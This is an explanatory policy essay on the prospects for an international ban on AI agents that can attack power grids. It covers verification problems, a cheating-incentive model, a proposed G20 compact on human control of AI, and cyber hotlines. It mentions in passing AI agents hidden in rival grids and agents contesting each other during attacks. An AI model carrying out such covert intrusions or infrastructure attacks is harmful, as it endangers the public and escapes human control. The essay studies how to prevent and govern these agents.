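In 2015, experts from twenty countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not conduct cyber operations that violate international law and intentionally damage critical infrastructure. The UN General Assembly backed their report that December, the same month hackers cut off power in Ukraine.

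Some states violate the norm, and it also has gaps. It is not a treaty, and it does not clearly forbid a state from hiding in a rival's grid without disrupting it. In wartime, the law can allow attacks on a power supply that serves military purposes. Proposals for a firmer ban have made little progress. Microsoft called for a binding convention in 2017, and in 2021 President Biden gave President Putin a list of sixteen kinds of infrastructure, including energy, that should be off limits. If a cyberattack did cause the blackout in Caracas in January 2026, the United States will find it harder to argue for such a ban.

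Verification is the main obstacle to a ban on AI agents that can attack power grids. The body that oversees the chemical weapons ban, which Brown and colleagues cite as a precedent, can send inspectors to visit factories and count stockpiles, but a government can copy an agent in seconds and store it anywhere. Inspectors who searched a utility for a rival's agents would also learn how to attack it. Even if they found an intruder, the access a spy uses looks much like the access an attacker needs. A ban on causing blackouts would be easier to check because everyone notices a blackout, though investigators would still have to prove who caused it.

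A simple model shows when cheating pays. Suppose a working ban is worth 1 a year to a government, and breaking it by surprise is worth 5, once. If each future year counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, keeping the ban is worth:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10

Breaking the ban is worth only 5 if it then collapses, so the government complies. If investigators identify the culprit only half the time, the ban may survive, which raises the value of breaking it to about 9.5. In a crisis, leaders who expect a war may count each year for only half as much as the one before. Keeping the ban is then worth only 2, so they gain more by cheating even if they are certain to be caught. Such an agreement would probably hold best in peacetime, when it is least needed. It might still be useful if it discouraged states from hiding agents in each other's grids years in advance.

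On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham made a broader appeal, calling on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants the G20 countries to adopt a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Its first principle is that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others concern openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors.

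The G20 is a sensible place to start because it includes the United States, China and Russia. But the compact is aimed mainly at the companies that develop AI. It does not mention military cyber agents or attacks on grids, and a state could sign it and keep its agents secret. The technology needed to uphold the principle may also not exist yet. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Britain's own AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. A narrower promise has a precedent in the November 2024 agreement between Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

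Governments can set up hotlines without needing inspectors. The United States and Russia agreed in 2013 to set up a direct telephone line for cyber incidents. A call could reach the other government within the hour, long before investigators had worked out what happened, though it could not interrupt two agents in the middle of a contest. The caller could say that an outage had spread further than intended, or offer technical details to help engineers find and remove the agent. Leaders might not believe the message, and a government that denies having an agent would find it hard to apologise for it. The other government may also refuse to talk, as China did in February 2023 when the Pentagon asked for a call with its defence minister after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.
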